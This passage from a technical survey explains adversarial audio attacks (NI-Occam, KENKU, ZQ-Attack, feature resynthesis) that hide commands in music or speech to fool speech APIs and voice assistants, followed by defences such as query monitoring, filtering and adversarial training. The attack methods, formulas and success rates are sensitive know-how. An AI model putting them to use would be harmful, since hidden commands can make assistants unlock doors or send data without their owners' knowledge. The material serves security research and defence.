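These success rates are the share of target words transcribed correctly, so a transcript with eight of ten right counts as 80%, even though a voice assistant might not carry out the command. Still, 81% with so little noise is much better than the results of the earlier experiments, which almost completely failed.

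To find out whether pretraining was responsible, the researchers trained versions of Wav2Vec2 without it. These were less accurate, which could itself have affected transfer, so they also tested a pretrained version fine-tuned on only ten hours of transcribed speech. Its word error rate was about the same as that of the smaller unpretrained version (11.1% and 11.3%). When alterations computed on a larger pretrained model were tested on both, the pretrained version's transcripts had a 43% character-level match with the target, and the unpretrained version's had 11%. Two unrelated sentences typically match by 15% to 20%, so 11% amounts to no transfer.

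Olivier and colleagues explain this by arguing that a targeted attack transfers only if the two recognisers rely on many of the same features, and that self-supervised training leads different recognisers to learn similar ones. This is compatible with the study by Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues, which looked for obstacles to transfer, since pretraining may remove some of them. (Hadi Abdullah is an author of both papers.) There is also some support for the idea that the older audio was too specific to its surrogate, because transfer got worse when the researchers switched off dropout. Dropout randomly disables parts of the surrogate at each step, which makes it harder to exploit the quirks of one model.

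All of these recognisers were public, and transfer was strongest between those pretrained on the same kind of speech. An attacker usually doesn't know how a commercial provider trained its recogniser, so the 81% can't be assumed to apply to speech APIs.

### Rebuilding a command inside music

Zheng and colleagues presented NI-Occam (non-interactive Occam) together with Occam in 2021, but the two methods have little in common. NI-Occam tries to improve transfer by making the audio more like natural speech. It computes everything on one public recogniser, Kaldi's ASpIRE model, and targets voice assistants over the air.

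As in Devil's Whisper, the program alters the song until Kaldi gives it the same sequence of speech sounds as a spoken command. The new part comes from model inversion, a type of attack that reconstructs a model's input from its output. Model inversion normally starts from random noise, whereas an adversarial attack has to start from the song. Zheng and colleagues combine the two by adding strong random noise $z$ to the song at every step:

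$$\min_{x^*} J(x^* + z,\, s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_i |x_i - x^*_i| < \epsilon.$$

Here $s$ is the sequence of speech sounds and $J$ measures how far Kaldi's output is from $s$. At first, the noise largely drowns out the song, so the program can't rely on small changes that only work with that music and has to build up the features of the command itself. The noise then fades gradually, which makes it easier to find a stable solution.

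The resulting audio should contain the parts of a spoken command that any recogniser needs, blended into the music well enough that people can't separate them. Zheng and colleagues chose voice assistants because they are designed for commands and pick them out more readily than general speech APIs.

They tested ten commands on each of five assistants, with the loudspeaker about 15 centimetres away in a quiet laboratory. A recording counted as successful if it worked within three plays. For comparison, they also mixed the spoken command directly into the song:

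| Voice assistant | NI-Occam | Command mixed into the song |
|---|---|---|
| Apple Siri | 6/10 | 5/10 |
| iFlytek | 6/10 | 1/10 |
| Microsoft Cortana | 6/10 | 1/10 |
| Google Assistant | 4/10 | 1/10 |
| Amazon Echo | 4/10 | 2/10 |
| Average success rate | 52% | 20% |
| Average SNR | 9.65 dB | 7.00 dB |

NI-Occam succeeded more often than the simple mix, even though the mix had about 1.8 times as much added power, but on Siri the difference was only one command. Playing the audio more times raised NI-Occam's success rate to 70%, and the rate was 71.7% in a larger test with 60 commands.

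Thirty-seven volunteers listened to the recordings that had worked. Averaged over the five assistants, 11% of the responses to NI-Occam's audio described it as normal, 60% as noisy and 29% as containing speech. Volunteers recognised more than half of the command about 6% of the time after one listen and 9% after two. With the simple mix, every response mentioned speech, and volunteers recognised the command 86% of the time after one listen. (The paper says that all the volunteers could recognise the mixed-in commands, but its own figures show only that they all heard someone talking.)

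NI-Occam therefore hides the words well, but listeners can still tell that something is wrong with the song. The attack also seems to depend on the target being a voice assistant. When Wu and colleagues sent its audio over the line to five speech APIs, only 12 of 50 attempts succeeded, none of them against Alibaba.

### Matching acoustic features directly

KENKU needs no surrogate recogniser at all. It alters the song until its acoustic features (MFCCs) resemble those of the spoken command. If $c$ is a synthesised recording of the command, $x$ the song and $\delta$ the alteration, the program minimises

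$$L(\delta) = \lVert \text{MFCC}(x + \delta) - \text{MFCC}(c) \rVert_2 + \lambda \lVert \delta \rVert_2.$$

The first term makes the song look like the command to a recogniser, and the second keeps the alteration small. $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Suppose one alteration has a feature distance of 6 and a size of 1, while another has a feature distance of 2 and a size of 3. With $\lambda = 1$, the totals are 7 and 5, so the program chooses the larger alteration, which is more likely to work. With $\lambda = 3$, the totals are 9 and 11, so it chooses the smaller one.

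The MFCC calculation is a fixed series of transforms with a logarithm in the middle, so the program can compute exact gradients through it without a neural network. This makes the attack fast. Wu and colleagues report about 30 seconds per recording, compared with half an hour to an hour for the other attacks they tested.

KENKU doesn't assume that the target uses MFCCs. The paper argues that these features have proved good at capturing what distinguishes speech sounds, so a recogniser that processes sound in another way should still respond to them. This claim is empirical, and the paper concedes that KENKU could fail against a recogniser with better features.

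### Where KENKU still uses the target

KENKU's optimisation sends nothing to the target, but the attack isn't strictly zero-query because Wu and colleagues use the target's transcripts to choose $\lambda$ for each service. They make a small set of recordings with one value and check how many work. They then raise $\lambda$ if the success rate is high but the alteration is too noticeable, or lower it if too few work. This is another binary search, and seven rounds with ten commands in each would take 70 queries.

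An attacker needs to do the search only once per service, because the same value works for other commands. The paper also reports that one group of settings works for almost all cases, so an attacker might be able to skip the search. The remaining queries test finished recordings. The success rate is the share of commands for which at least one recording works, and an attacker who can't test the recordings doesn't know which ones work.

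Over the line, all ten commands worked on each of the five services (Google, Microsoft, Alibaba, Tencent and iFlytek), at an average SNR of 12.04 dB. Devil's Whisper succeeded in 35 of 50 cases in the same test. The SNR comparison is less reliable than it looks. Wu and colleagues give 9.23 dB for Devil's Whisper and 9.65 dB for NI-Occam. These are exactly the averages that Zheng and colleagues published two years earlier, so they probably come from that paper rather than from new measurements.

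The over-the-air results were much weaker. Wu and colleagues played the audio up to three times from a laptop to Siri, Google Assistant and Alexa on a phone. The success rate was 60% at 10 centimetres, 50% at 30 centimetres and 16.7% at one metre. At 30 centimetres, Devil's Whisper reached 40% and NI-Occam 26.7%.

KENKU can also produce a noisy command without music, like the hidden voice attack by Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues. In this version, the second term rewards distance from the original command instead of penalising the alteration. Every command worked on all five services, but listeners understood 46.0% of the recordings after one listen and 69.8% after two.

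Wu and colleagues also tested the older attack's time domain inversion. Listeners understood 46.4% of those recordings after one listen and 71.0% after two, so the attack's inventors were evidently too optimistic in expecting people to hear only noise, at least for this version.

### ZQ-Attack: several surrogates at once

In *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) present ZQ-Attack, which returns to computing gradients on surrogate recognisers but uses four of them. They expect an alteration that fools several different recognisers to exploit something those recognisers have in common, which an unknown recogniser may share.

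ZQ-Attack sorts modern recognisers into two broad families. Convolutional networks are good at detecting patterns within a short stretch of the spectrum, while Transformers can relate frames that are far apart. The four surrogates are small public models. ContextNet and Citrinet are convolutional, and two versions of Conformer use Transformers. The division is rough, because Conformer also contains convolutions. The two Conformers also turn sound into text differently, so the selection varies more than the two families suggest.

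Like Occam, ZQ-Attack starts from a synthesised command. The program mixes the command into a song and looks for the lowest volume at which all four surrogates still transcribe it correctly. It repeats this for different starting points in the song and chooses the one that allows the lowest volume. For example, if the command needed 30% of its full volume when starting after one second but only 18% after two, the program would choose the second position. ZQ-Attack uses only the local surrogates for this search, whereas Occam had to query the target.

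The program then improves the mixture with gradients. The obvious way to use four surrogates is to compute a gradient on each and average them, but this ignores how a change that helps on one recogniser affects the next. ZQ-Attack instead goes through the surrogates in random order. For surrogate $j$, it computes gradients at the current alteration $\delta_0$ and at every version that the previous surrogates have produced in this round, then takes a step based on their average:

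$$\delta_j = \delta_0 - \frac{\alpha}{j} \sum_{i=0}^{j-1} \nabla L_j(\delta_i + z).$$

$L_j$ is the loss on that surrogate, $\alpha$ the step size and $z$ a little random noise. After the last of the $K$ surrogates, the program moves the alteration part of the way towards the average of the new versions:

$$\delta \leftarrow \eta \, \frac{\delta_1 + \dots + \delta_K}{K} + (1 - \eta)\, \delta_0.$$

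For example, take two surrogates, a recording with two samples, a step size of 0.5, no noise and a current alteration of (0, 0). The first surrogate's gradient is (−2, −2), so its version is (1, 1). The second surrogate's gradient is (−2, 2) at the starting point and (−2, 4) at the first surrogate's version. These gradients average (−2, 3), so the second surrogate's version is (1, −1.5). The two versions average (1, −0.25), and with $\eta = 0.5$ the new alteration is (0.5, −0.125). Both versions raise the first sample, so their average does too. They change the second sample in opposite directions, so most of that change cancels out.

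The loss has three parts. The first is the surrogate's own training loss for the target command, such as the CTC loss. The second is the MFCC distance that KENKU uses. The third penalises changes that are large relative to the carrier at the same moment, because louder music hides larger changes. For the same reason, a cap limits the change to each sample to a fixed fraction of that sample's value. If the fraction were a tenth, the change could have at most a hundredth of the song's power, so the SNR would be at least 20 dB.

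After each round, the program keeps the recording if all four surrogates transcribe it as the command. One run takes about ten minutes on a single graphics card and can produce many such recordings.

### Results on four online services

Fang and colleagues hid ten everyday commands in five songs and sent the audio over the line to the speech APIs of Microsoft, Tencent, Alibaba and OpenAI. OpenAI's service ran Whisper large-v2, which is a public model, but the attack didn't use it as a surrogate. They also repeated the test with Occam and KENKU. The success rates are by command:

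| Attack | Microsoft | Tencent | Alibaba | OpenAI | Average SNR | Queries per recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZQ-Attack | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 21.91 dB | 0 |
| Occam | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 12.54 dB | 30,000 |
| KENKU | 10/10 | 8/10 | 0/10 | 9/10 | 12.72 dB | a few |

ZQ-Attack's alterations had about a ninth as much power as Occam's. The first test covered only 40 combinations of command and service, but the attack also succeeded on all four services in a second test with 20 different commands and one song, with average SNRs between 22.35 and 26.45 dB. All ten of the original commands also worked on Whisper large-v3, at an SNR of 23.49 dB. KENKU failed completely on Alibaba, where it had worked for every command a year earlier. Fang and colleagues suspect that an update to the service was the cause.

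They also tried one, two and four surrogates, with ten commands and one song. The average success rate was 81.25% with one surrogate, 98.75% with two and 100% with four. Using four instead of one also raised the SNR by 5.35 dB, so the alteration had less than a third of the power. Most commands transferred from a single surrogate, so the main benefit of using more was a weaker alteration.

An 81% success rate with one surrogate is surprising after the earlier failures, but the starting point probably explains much of it. Carlini and Wagner's method starts from the carrier and adds whatever makes one recogniser output the target, while ZQ-Attack starts from real speech that many recognisers would transcribe correctly if it were loud enough. The comparison with other attacks doesn't include the starting mixture, so it doesn't show how much of the transfer comes from the faint spoken command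 and how much from the later gradient steps.

Results on 16 public recognisers fit this explanation. All ten commands worked on every recogniser, but more accurate recognisers tended to need weaker alterations. Within the Whisper family, the average SNR rose from 17.88 dB on the base model to 23.74 dB on the large one. It was only about 13 dB on two older convolutional models, Jasper and QuartzNet. Fang and colleagues suggest that a better recogniser is also better at picking up subtle alterations. Similarity to the surrogates seems to matter less than accuracy. ContextNet and Citrinet, whose small versions served as surrogates, needed stronger alterations than Whisper, which has a different architecture.

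### What 100% means without queries

ZQ-Attack's 100% success rate means that at least one recording of each command worked on each service. The researchers made the recordings without using the target service's responses, but they used those responses to find out which recordings worked.

In the researchers' test with 20 commands, the SNRs for "turn on the TV" range from 17.18 to 25.55 dB across the services. The SNR depends only on the recording, so the different values mean that the researchers reported different recordings for different services. An attacker who can't query the target would have to choose one recording without knowing whether it works, so the 21.91 dB average may be higher than such an attacker could safely aim for.

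The over-the-air test gives a better idea of the attacker's chances. Fang and colleagues made ten recordings for each of ten commands and played each recording up to three times to Siri and Alexa, with the loudspeaker about 10 centimetres away in a quiet office. Every command worked on both devices, at an average SNR of 15.77 dB, but on average only 6.6 of the ten recordings per command did, so a recording chosen at random would work about two-thirds of the time. That is still a strong result for an attack without any feedback, and better than NI-Occam's, which worked for nine of 20 commands in the same study. The failures may not matter to an attacker who can play all ten recordings in turn, though people nearby might notice the repeated attempts.

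### Conflicting listening tests

KENKU's listening test found its recordings much harder to notice than those of earlier attacks. A year later, the test in the ZQ-Attack paper found them very easy to understand. The table shows what people heard through ordinary loudspeakers in Fang and colleagues' study, and the results that the inventors of Occam and KENKU had reported:

| Recordings | Tested by | Sounded normal | Heard talking | Recognised the command, one listen |
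|---|---|---|---|---|
| KENKU | Wu and colleagues | 44.0% | 16.4% | 1.6% |
| KENKU | Fang and colleagues | 0.0% | 93.7% | 56.8% |
| Occam | Zheng and colleagues | 37.8% | 26.6% | 9.0% |
| Occam | Fang and colleagues | 5.3% | 78.9% | 29.5% |
| ZQ-Attack | Fang and colleagues | 13.2% | 15.3% | 3.2% |

The number of queries explains some of the gap for Occam. The recordings in the original test took 200,000 queries each, while the new ones probably took the 30,000 used in the main comparison. The gap for KENKU has no such explanation, and its average SNR was even slightly higher in the later study (12.72 dB, compared with 12.04 dB).

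The listeners may account for part of the difference. Wu and colleagues collected 50 responses per recording from native English speakers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where researchers can't check how carefully people listen. Fang and colleagues had 38 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, listen to the same ten commands from three attacks, so they could learn what to expect. The two groups may also have used different settings for KENKU. The gap between 1.6% and 56.8% is still too large to treat either figure as a reliable measure of how well KENKU hides a command. The contradiction isn't simply a dispute between rival groups, because three researchers, Qian Wang, Qi Li and Chao Shen, co-wrote all three papers.

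ZQ-Attack did better than both in this test, but listeners described 72% of its recordings as noisy. When they heard all the recordings again on noise-cancelling headphones, 46.3% of the responses to ZQ-Attack mentioned talking, and listeners recognised the command 15.3% of the time after one listen. Headphones reveal more detail, but the listeners had also heard every recording before, so the study can't separate the two effects. "Open the door" was the easiest command to notice and "send a text" the hardest, perhaps because vowels carry more energy than consonants.

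### Altering speech features and resynthesising the sound

*Beyond Waveform Robustness*, from June 2026, directly changes the representations that Olivier and colleagues thought recognisers share, then rebuilds the speech from the altered versions. Its attack is untargeted and keeps the words clear to people, so it would suit the dissident better than someone who wants to control a voice assistant.

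A self-supervised network called WavLM first turns the speech into a list of numbers for each frame. The program adds a small change $\delta$ to these numbers, and a vocoder turns them back into sound. If $E$ is the WavLM encoder and $V$ the vocoder, the adversarial recording is

$$x^* = V(E(x) + \delta), \qquad \frac{\lVert \delta \rVert}{\lVert E(x) \rVert} \leq \rho.$$

The cap $\rho$ limits the change relative to the size of the original features. The surrogate is Whisper-small, a public recogniser. The program computes gradients through the recogniser and the vocoder and adjusts $\delta$ to make the correct transcript less likely. It also penalises excess high-frequency energy and features that jump too much from one frame to the next, because both can make resynthesised speech sound unnatural.

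The main English test used 999 audiobook recordings. Whisper-small's word error rate rose from 4.75% to 75.4%, but this is a white-box result because the attack used that model's gradients. On recognisers not used to make the audio, the word error rate was 53.0% for Whisper-large, 42.1% for a version of Wav2Vec2 and 39.8% for a version of HuBERT. Most of the older attacks in the comparison had little effect on the Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT models. When the researchers removed the part of the loss that attacks the recogniser, the word error rate was 6.6%, so resynthesis alone doesn't explain the errors.

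The ten volunteers in the listening test transcribed the altered speech with a word error rate of 5.47%. They heard no difference between the original and altered versions in 86% of pairs. In a preliminary over-the-air test with 100 recordings from three speakers, the word error rate was 7.45% for the original speech and 78.23% for the altered speech.

Shared features plausibly explain the transfer, since WavLM, Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT all use self-supervised learning. However, Whisper-large was easier to fool than either of the other two, apparently because it belongs to the same family as the surrogate. The paper leaves commercial speech services to future work.

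In *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization*, Jin, Su and colleagues (2025) also work with acoustic representations to try to make adversarial audio less dependent on a single model. *TransferBreaker* (2026) deals with blocking transfer to fine-tuned recognisers.

*Hearing Without Noticing?* (ICML 2026) tests a newer attack on five commercial speech APIs and three voice assistants. The attack chooses music that suits the command and uses a loss function designed around what listeners pay attention to, rather than only keeping the alteration small. The researchers report that it was more effective and harder to notice than earlier attacks. In a study with 200 participants, 55.6% took the over-the-air recordings for harmless audio, an improvement of more than 20% over existing methods. The paper describes the attack as black-box,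 which can include attacks that use queries, so these results may not show how well audio transfers without queries.

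## Defences for speech services

A provider can't stop people from computing adversarial audio on their own machines, but it controls how much its service reveals, how many recordings it accepts from one customer, how it processes recordings before transcription, and how it trains the recogniser. Companies that build voice assistants can also add checks before the assistant acts on a transcript.

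### Returning less information

The simplest defence is to withhold confidence scores or round them. Suppose two successive alterations to the audio raise a transcript's score from 0.612 to 0.618 and then to 0.624. An attacker who sees all three digits knows that both alterations helped. If the service rounds to one decimal place, the attacker sees 0.6 each time and cannot tell from the scores whether either alteration helped.

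Limiting the scores that services return would not hinder many of the attacks on commercial services much. Taori and colleagues' genetic algorithm already needs far more detail than the services return, and Devil's Whisper can work without scores.

A speaker recognition test seems to support hiding scores more strongly. Researchers tried both Occam and FakeBob, an attack that relies on scores, on two Microsoft services. The speaker identification service returned only a name and one of three confidence levels. None of the 400 targeted FakeBob recordings worked on the two services, whereas all of Occam's did. However, the researchers suspect that an upgrade had stopped FakeBob's audio from transferring to Microsoft's systems, so the coarse scores may not be the reason it failed.

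Decision-only attacks survive because they need only the transcript, which a transcription service can't withhold.

Removing word scores would barely affect the newer attacks, and it would inconvenience customers, who use the scores to help decide which parts of a transcript a person should check.

### Limiting and monitoring queries

A limit on queries slows some attacks far more than others. If a provider accepted 1,000 recordings a day from each account, Occam's 30,000 queries would take a month, and TAINT's 1,500 queries would take a day and a half. The Kenansville attack needs at most 15 queries and ALIF about 350 (ten attempts of about 35 each), so both would finish within the first day. ZQ-Attack needs no queries to compute its audio. The provider would also have to exempt customers such as businesses that transcribe phone calls, which may send far more than 1,000 recordings a day.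 An attacker could register as such a business or open several accounts.

The provider could instead look for suspicious patterns in the queries it receives. Occam sends thousands of slightly different versions of the same recording, which few honest customers would do. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposes a defence that uses a neural network to measure how similar queries are. In the paper's tests, this defence easily detected the best black-box attacks of the time.

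*Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) applies the same idea to attackers who make a model perform a task its owner didn't intend. Under its detection rule, the service stores a customer's last $k$ queries. When a new query arrives, the service calculates its average distance from the stored ones. If the average is below a threshold, the service flags an attack and deletes the stored queries.

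For example, let $k$ be 3 and the threshold 10. A new recording at distances of 4, 6 and 5 from the stored ones has an average of 5, so the service flags it. A recording from a customer who sends unrelated audio might be at distances of 40, 55 and 70, which average 55, so the service does not flag it.

The store must refill after each flag, so the service can flag at most one in every $k+1$ queries. With $k = 50$, Occam's 30,000 queries could produce up to 588 flags and TAINT's 1,500 up to 29. A Kenansville search or a single ALIF attempt would end before the detector made its first comparison.

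The evidence for this defence comes from images, and comparable tests on speech seem to be lacking. Similarity is harder to measure in audio. Delaying a recording by a hundredth of a second changes nearly every sample without changing how it sounds, so the service would have to compare acoustic features instead of waveforms. Honest customers also send similar recordings, such as "turn on the light" in the same voice every evening, or thousands of calls that start with the same greeting. The provider would also have to keep some record of its customers' audio, which many customers might not want.

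An attacker can respond with query blinding, which disguises each query so that it no longer resembles earlier ones but still produces a useful answer. Query blinding and the 2019 defence have the same inventors, and they report that their detector withstood it. This is encouraging, but they were testing their own defence, and detection does nothing against an attacker who sends no queries.

### Altering the recording before transcription

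A service can also change every recording slightly before it reaches the recogniser, to try to destroy any fragile alterations an attacker has made. Smoothing replaces each sample with the average or median of the sample and its neighbours. If three successive samples are 4, 11 and 6, the middle one becomes 7 with averaging or 6 with the median. Resampling removes high frequencies. A recording with 16,000 samples a second can contain frequencies up to 8 kHz, but one with 12,000 only up to 6 kHz, so converting to the lower rate and back removes everything above 6 kHz.

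The inventors of Occam and NI-Occam tried both methods on their own recordings. The success rates are by recording:

| Change to the recording | Occam | NI-Occam |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 60% |
| Smoothing with one neighbour on each side | 20% | 40% |
| Smoothing with three neighbours on each side | 0% | 40% |
| Resampling to 12 kHz and back | 0% | 30% |

Occam's recordings are fragile because the search stops at a point where the service barely recognises the command. NI-Occam rebuilds the features of a spoken command inside the song, and these features survive better.

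The same difference appeared with a detector that compares the transcript of part of a recording with that of the whole, the kind that failed against the Kenansville attack. This detector scored a perfect 1 on Occam's recordings but only 0.68 on NI-Occam's.

The results for Occam probably overstate how well the defences work. The researchers seem to have generated the attack audio without the defence in place and applied the defence afterwards. If a provider smoothed every recording, it would smooth Occam's queries too, and the search would keep only changes that survived smoothing. The search would still start from a synthesised command, which smoothing is unlikely to destroy. The attack would then probably still succeed, but with a stronger alteration to the audio.

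An attacker may be able to work around a defence that alters the audio. TAINT's search coped with the compression in video calls by sending its candidate audio through the call, and the Occam paper warns that an attacker who knows the sampling rates could compensate for resampling.

More elaborate defences try to restore the original speech. AudioPure, for example, uses a diffusion model, a type of generative model that learns to turn noise into realistic data. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* compares it with a low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies, and with two other defences, WaveGuard and PVP Vote. The researchers computed the adversarial audio on an unprotected copy of Whisper-small and then sent it to protected copies. The table gives the word error rate on English audiobooks for two gradient attacks that add noise (PGD and VMI-FGSM) and for the paper's own attack, which alters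 speech features and resynthesises the sound:

| Audio | No defence | Low-pass filter | WaveGuard | AudioPure | PVP Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary speech | 4.8% | 6.5% | 6.8% | 6.2% | 4.8% |
| PGD | 61.1% | 16.3% | 15.5% | 8.4% | 45.6% |
| VMI-FGSM | 78.8% | 42.0% | 55.4% | 42.4% | 78.3% |
| Feature attack | 75.4% | 68.4% | 57.0% | 70.9% | 78.6% |

AudioPure almost completely undid PGD, at a cost of 1.4 percentage points on ordinary speech, but it had little effect on the feature attack. A plausible reason is that the vocoder generates the entire recording, so there is no separate layer of noise to remove. The attack succeeded without being tuned to any of the defences. (The results for Chinese are less reliable. They give AudioPure an error rate of 27.7% on ordinary speech but only 6.0% on speech under one of the attacks, so one of the figures is probably wrong.)

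Restoring speech can also cause a much larger loss of accuracy on ordinary speech. In an experiment reported in *TransferBreaker*, a different diffusion-based defence raised the word error rate on ordinary Portuguese from 12.5% to 29.4%. Under attack, it reduced the rate from 83.6% to 54.4%, which is still too high for most uses.

### Dompteur: removing what people cannot hear

In *Dompteur*, Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021) try to make adversarial alterations audible, a more modest goal than stopping them. They see no point in assuming a limit on how strong the alterations may be, because an attacker can always replace a recording with a plain spoken command.

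Their first filter uses a model of hearing developed for audio compression. People can't hear a sound below a certain level, which depends on its frequency and rises when a louder sound masks it. For each frame $n$ and frequency $k$, the program compares the sound's level $S$ with the hearing threshold $H$:

$$M(n,k) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } S(n,k) \leq H(n,k) + \Phi, \\ 1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

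It then multiplies the sound by $M$, which removes everything marked with a zero. The setting $\Phi$, in decibels, makes the filter stricter. In this invented frame, a loud tone at 1,000 Hz hides the one at 1,100 Hz:

| Frequency | Level | Hearing threshold | With $\Phi = 0$ | With $\Phi = 12$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 Hz | 60 dB | 5 dB | kept | kept |
| 1,100 Hz | 35 dB | 42 dB | removed | removed |
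| 3,000 Hz | 20 dB | 12 dB | kept | removed |

At $\Phi = 12$, the filter also removes a tone that people could hear. A second filter discards everything below 200 Hz and above 7,000 Hz, where speech carries little information.

Eisenhofer and colleagues trained Kaldi from scratch on about 81 hours of filtered speech. The unprotected recogniser had a word error rate of 5.90%. With both filters, the rate was 6.10% at $\Phi = 0$ and 7.83% at $\Phi = 14$. When they gave the unprotected recogniser filtered speech, its error rate rose to 8.74%, which showed that an ordinary recogniser uses sounds people can't hear.

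They then tested the defence against a white-box attacker who knew about both filters and could compute gradients through them. The attacker tried to make 50 recordings, each about five seconds long, produce the transcript "send secret financial report". The table uses the segmental SNR, which averages the SNRs of 16-millisecond stretches, so it isn't directly comparable with the SNRs reported for other attacks:

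| Recogniser and attack | Successful recordings | Average segmental SNR |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected, ordinary attack | 50 of 50 | 5.8 dB |
| Unprotected, alteration hidden from listeners | 37 of 50 | 8.7 dB |
| Dompteur, $\Phi = 0$ | 50 of 50 | 3.4 dB |
| Dompteur, $\Phi = 6$ | 46 of 50 | −4.7 dB |
| Dompteur, $\Phi = 9$ | 27 of 50 | −7.1 dB |
| Dompteur, $\Phi = 12$ | 2 of 50 | −15.6 dB |
| Dompteur, $\Phi = 14$ | 0 of 50 | |

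The paper reports that the defence forced the attacker to add 24.33 dB of noise on average. This is the difference between the hidden attack on the unprotected recogniser and the attack at $\Phi = 12$, where only two recordings worked. At $\Phi = 0$, which hardly affects ordinary accuracy, the difference is about 5 dB and every recording still worked. The mild setting is still useful because the attacker can no longer hide the alteration where people can't hear it. In a listening test, 355 participants could easily tell the audio made for Dompteur apart from both ordinary recordings and the audio made for the unprotected recogniser.

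Attacks that used music, the usual carrier against commercial services, were harder to stop. At $\Phi = 0$, the attack succeeded with all 50 musical recordings, and their average segmental SNR was 3 dB higher than in the ordinary attack on the unprotected recogniser. At the stricter setting of $\Phi = 12$, it succeeded with three.

Dompteur would probably do little against most black-box attacks on speech APIs, because people can often already hear the changes these attacks make to the audio. It might do more against the Kenansville attack. If completely empty frequencies cause recognition errors because they never occur in training, training a recogniser on filtered speech would give it many examples of them. Eisenhofer and colleagues didn't test this.

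### Training on adversarial audio

When Occam's inventors tried adversarial training on a small Kaldi model, the success rate of NI-Occam fell to 30%, but the word error rate on ordinary speech rose from 10.69% to 19.82%. Training on only five hours of speech took about ten days on six graphics cards. With stronger alterations to the training audio, the model failed to learn.

The loss of accuracy has since become smaller. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* tests four kinds of adversarial training on Whisper-small, and each raised the word error rate on ordinary English by only about one percentage point. They reduced the error rate under PGD from 61% to between 8% and 10%, but under the feature attack it stayed between 67% and 71%. The training had made the models robust to small changes to the waveform, but the feature attack makes a different kind of change.

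*TransferBreaker*, from October 2026, studies a narrower case. Many organisations download a public recogniser such as Whisper, fine-tune it on their own recordings and keep the result private. An attacker can't see the private version but can compute adversarial audio on the public one. *TransferBreaker* tested this with four public recognisers, each fine-tuned on about 30 hours of Polish, Portuguese or Arabic. The attack was untargeted, with an SNR of at least 27 dB, so the alteration had at most about 1/500 of the speech's power. On average, it raised the fine-tuned recognisers' word error rate from 16.4% to 92.6%.

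In a separate experiment on Polish parliamentary speech, increasing the fine-tuning data from 30 to 1,000 hours lowered the error rate under attack by only four to five percentage points, to about 82%.

Standard adversarial training computes the alterations on the recogniser being trained, so it tries to protect it from every possible direction. TransferBreaker concentrates on alterations that an attacker could compute on the public model. Let $f_t$ be the private recogniser, $x$ a recording, $y$ its correct transcript and $\delta$ an alteration. Training minimises

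$$L = \ell(f_t(x), y) + \lambda_1\, \ell(f_t(x+\delta), y) + \frac{\lambda_2}{d}\, \lVert h_t(x+\delta) - h_b(x) \rVert_2^2.$$

The first term, the usual training loss $\ell$, keeps the recogniser accurate on ordinary speech. The second trains it to transcribe altered speech correctly. In the third, $h_t$ and $h_b$ are the internal representations of the private and public recognisers, each with $d$ numbers. This term pulls the private recogniser's representation of altered speech towards the public recogniser's representation of the same speech before alteration.

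Suppose the loss is 0.5 on the ordinary recording and 0.9 on the altered one, and their representations are (1, 2) and (1.4, 1.2). The squared distance between the representations is 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.8, and half of that is 0.4. With the paper's values of $\lambda_1 = 4$ and $\lambda_2 = 2.5$, the total is 0.5 + 3.6 + 1.0 = 5.1. Most of this total comes from the error on altered speech, so training mainly acts to reduce that error.

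Half the time, the program computes $\delta$ on the public recogniser alone. The other half, it starts with the public recogniser's gradient and gradually mixes in the private recogniser's until both have equal weight. The second method prepares the private recogniser for an attacker who knows about TransferBreaker and uses it to train an imitation of that recogniser.

The average word error rates over all four recognisers and three languages were:

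| Training | Ordinary speech | Attack computed on the public recogniser |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 16.4% | 92.6% |
| Standard adversarial training | 20.3% | 42.8% |
| TransferBreaker | 18.9% | 27.8% |

TransferBreaker gave better protection than standard adversarial training and reduced accuracy less. The protected recognisers also made fewer errors than the ordinary fine-tuned ones on Polish speech compressed as it would be in a phone call.

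TransferBreaker's advantage is much smaller against an attacker who knows the defence. To test this, the researchers trained an imitation of the protected recogniser by applying TransferBreaker to public audiobook recordings, then computed the adversarial audio on the imitation. For three of the recognisers in Polish and Portuguese, the average word error rate was 43.1% under this attack, compared with about 24% under the simple attack. Standard adversarial training gave 45.0%, so TransferBreaker's advantage was less than two percentage points. The error rate was between 45% and 53% when the imitation was also trained on the private training data, and between 54% and 61% when the attacker had full access to the protected recogniser.

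The second kind of alteration still helped. When the researchers trained only on alterations from the public recogniser, without the third term, the average rate under the simple attack was slightly lower, at 23%, but under the attack through an imitation it was nearly 57%.

One training pass through 30 hours of speech took 5.2 hours for Whisper-medium, compared with 0.42 hours for ordinary fine-tuning. The finished recogniser runs at normal speed, so an organisation needs the extra time only when it trains or updates the model.

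All the attacks in the study were untargeted and over the line. A recogniser that always returned the correct transcript would also resist targeted attacks, but one that gets more than a quarter of the words wrong might not. The study tested SNRs from 17 to 37 dB, while many attacks on commercial services use much stronger alterations, often around 10 dB. It reports no error bars, because repeating the training would have cost too much. Their absence matters little for the drop from 92.6% to 27.8%, but more for the two-point advantage over standard adversarial training.

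### Checks around the recogniser

A voice assistant can use liveness detection to reject a command even if the recogniser mistranscribes the audio. Liveness detection checks for signs that a sound came from a loudspeaker instead of a person's mouth, which should catch a command hidden in a song. An attacker can get around this by adding a short sound while a real person is speaking, as *PhantomSound* does. A transcription API can't use liveness detection, because it has to accept recorded sound, such as the films, podcasts and voicemail its customers upload.

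An assistant can also check whether the voice belongs to its owner. This should stop many songs and synthesised commands, although Occam's search fooled speaker recognition services too. Fooling both the speaker check and the speech recogniser with a single recording is harder, and the Occam paper leaves it for future work, giving Apple's HomePod as an example of a device that identifies the speaker first. The check doesn't help a transcription API either, since many of its customers need transcripts of speakers who are new to the service.

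A voice assistant can ask for confirmation before carrying out risky commands, such as unlocking a door or making a payment. A spoken "yes" is weak protection because an attacker can hide that too, as TSMAE did in "you eat salad". Entering a code on the owner's phone is safer but less convenient than speaking. The provider of a speech API doesn't know how customers will use a transcript, so the company that builds the application has to add this step.

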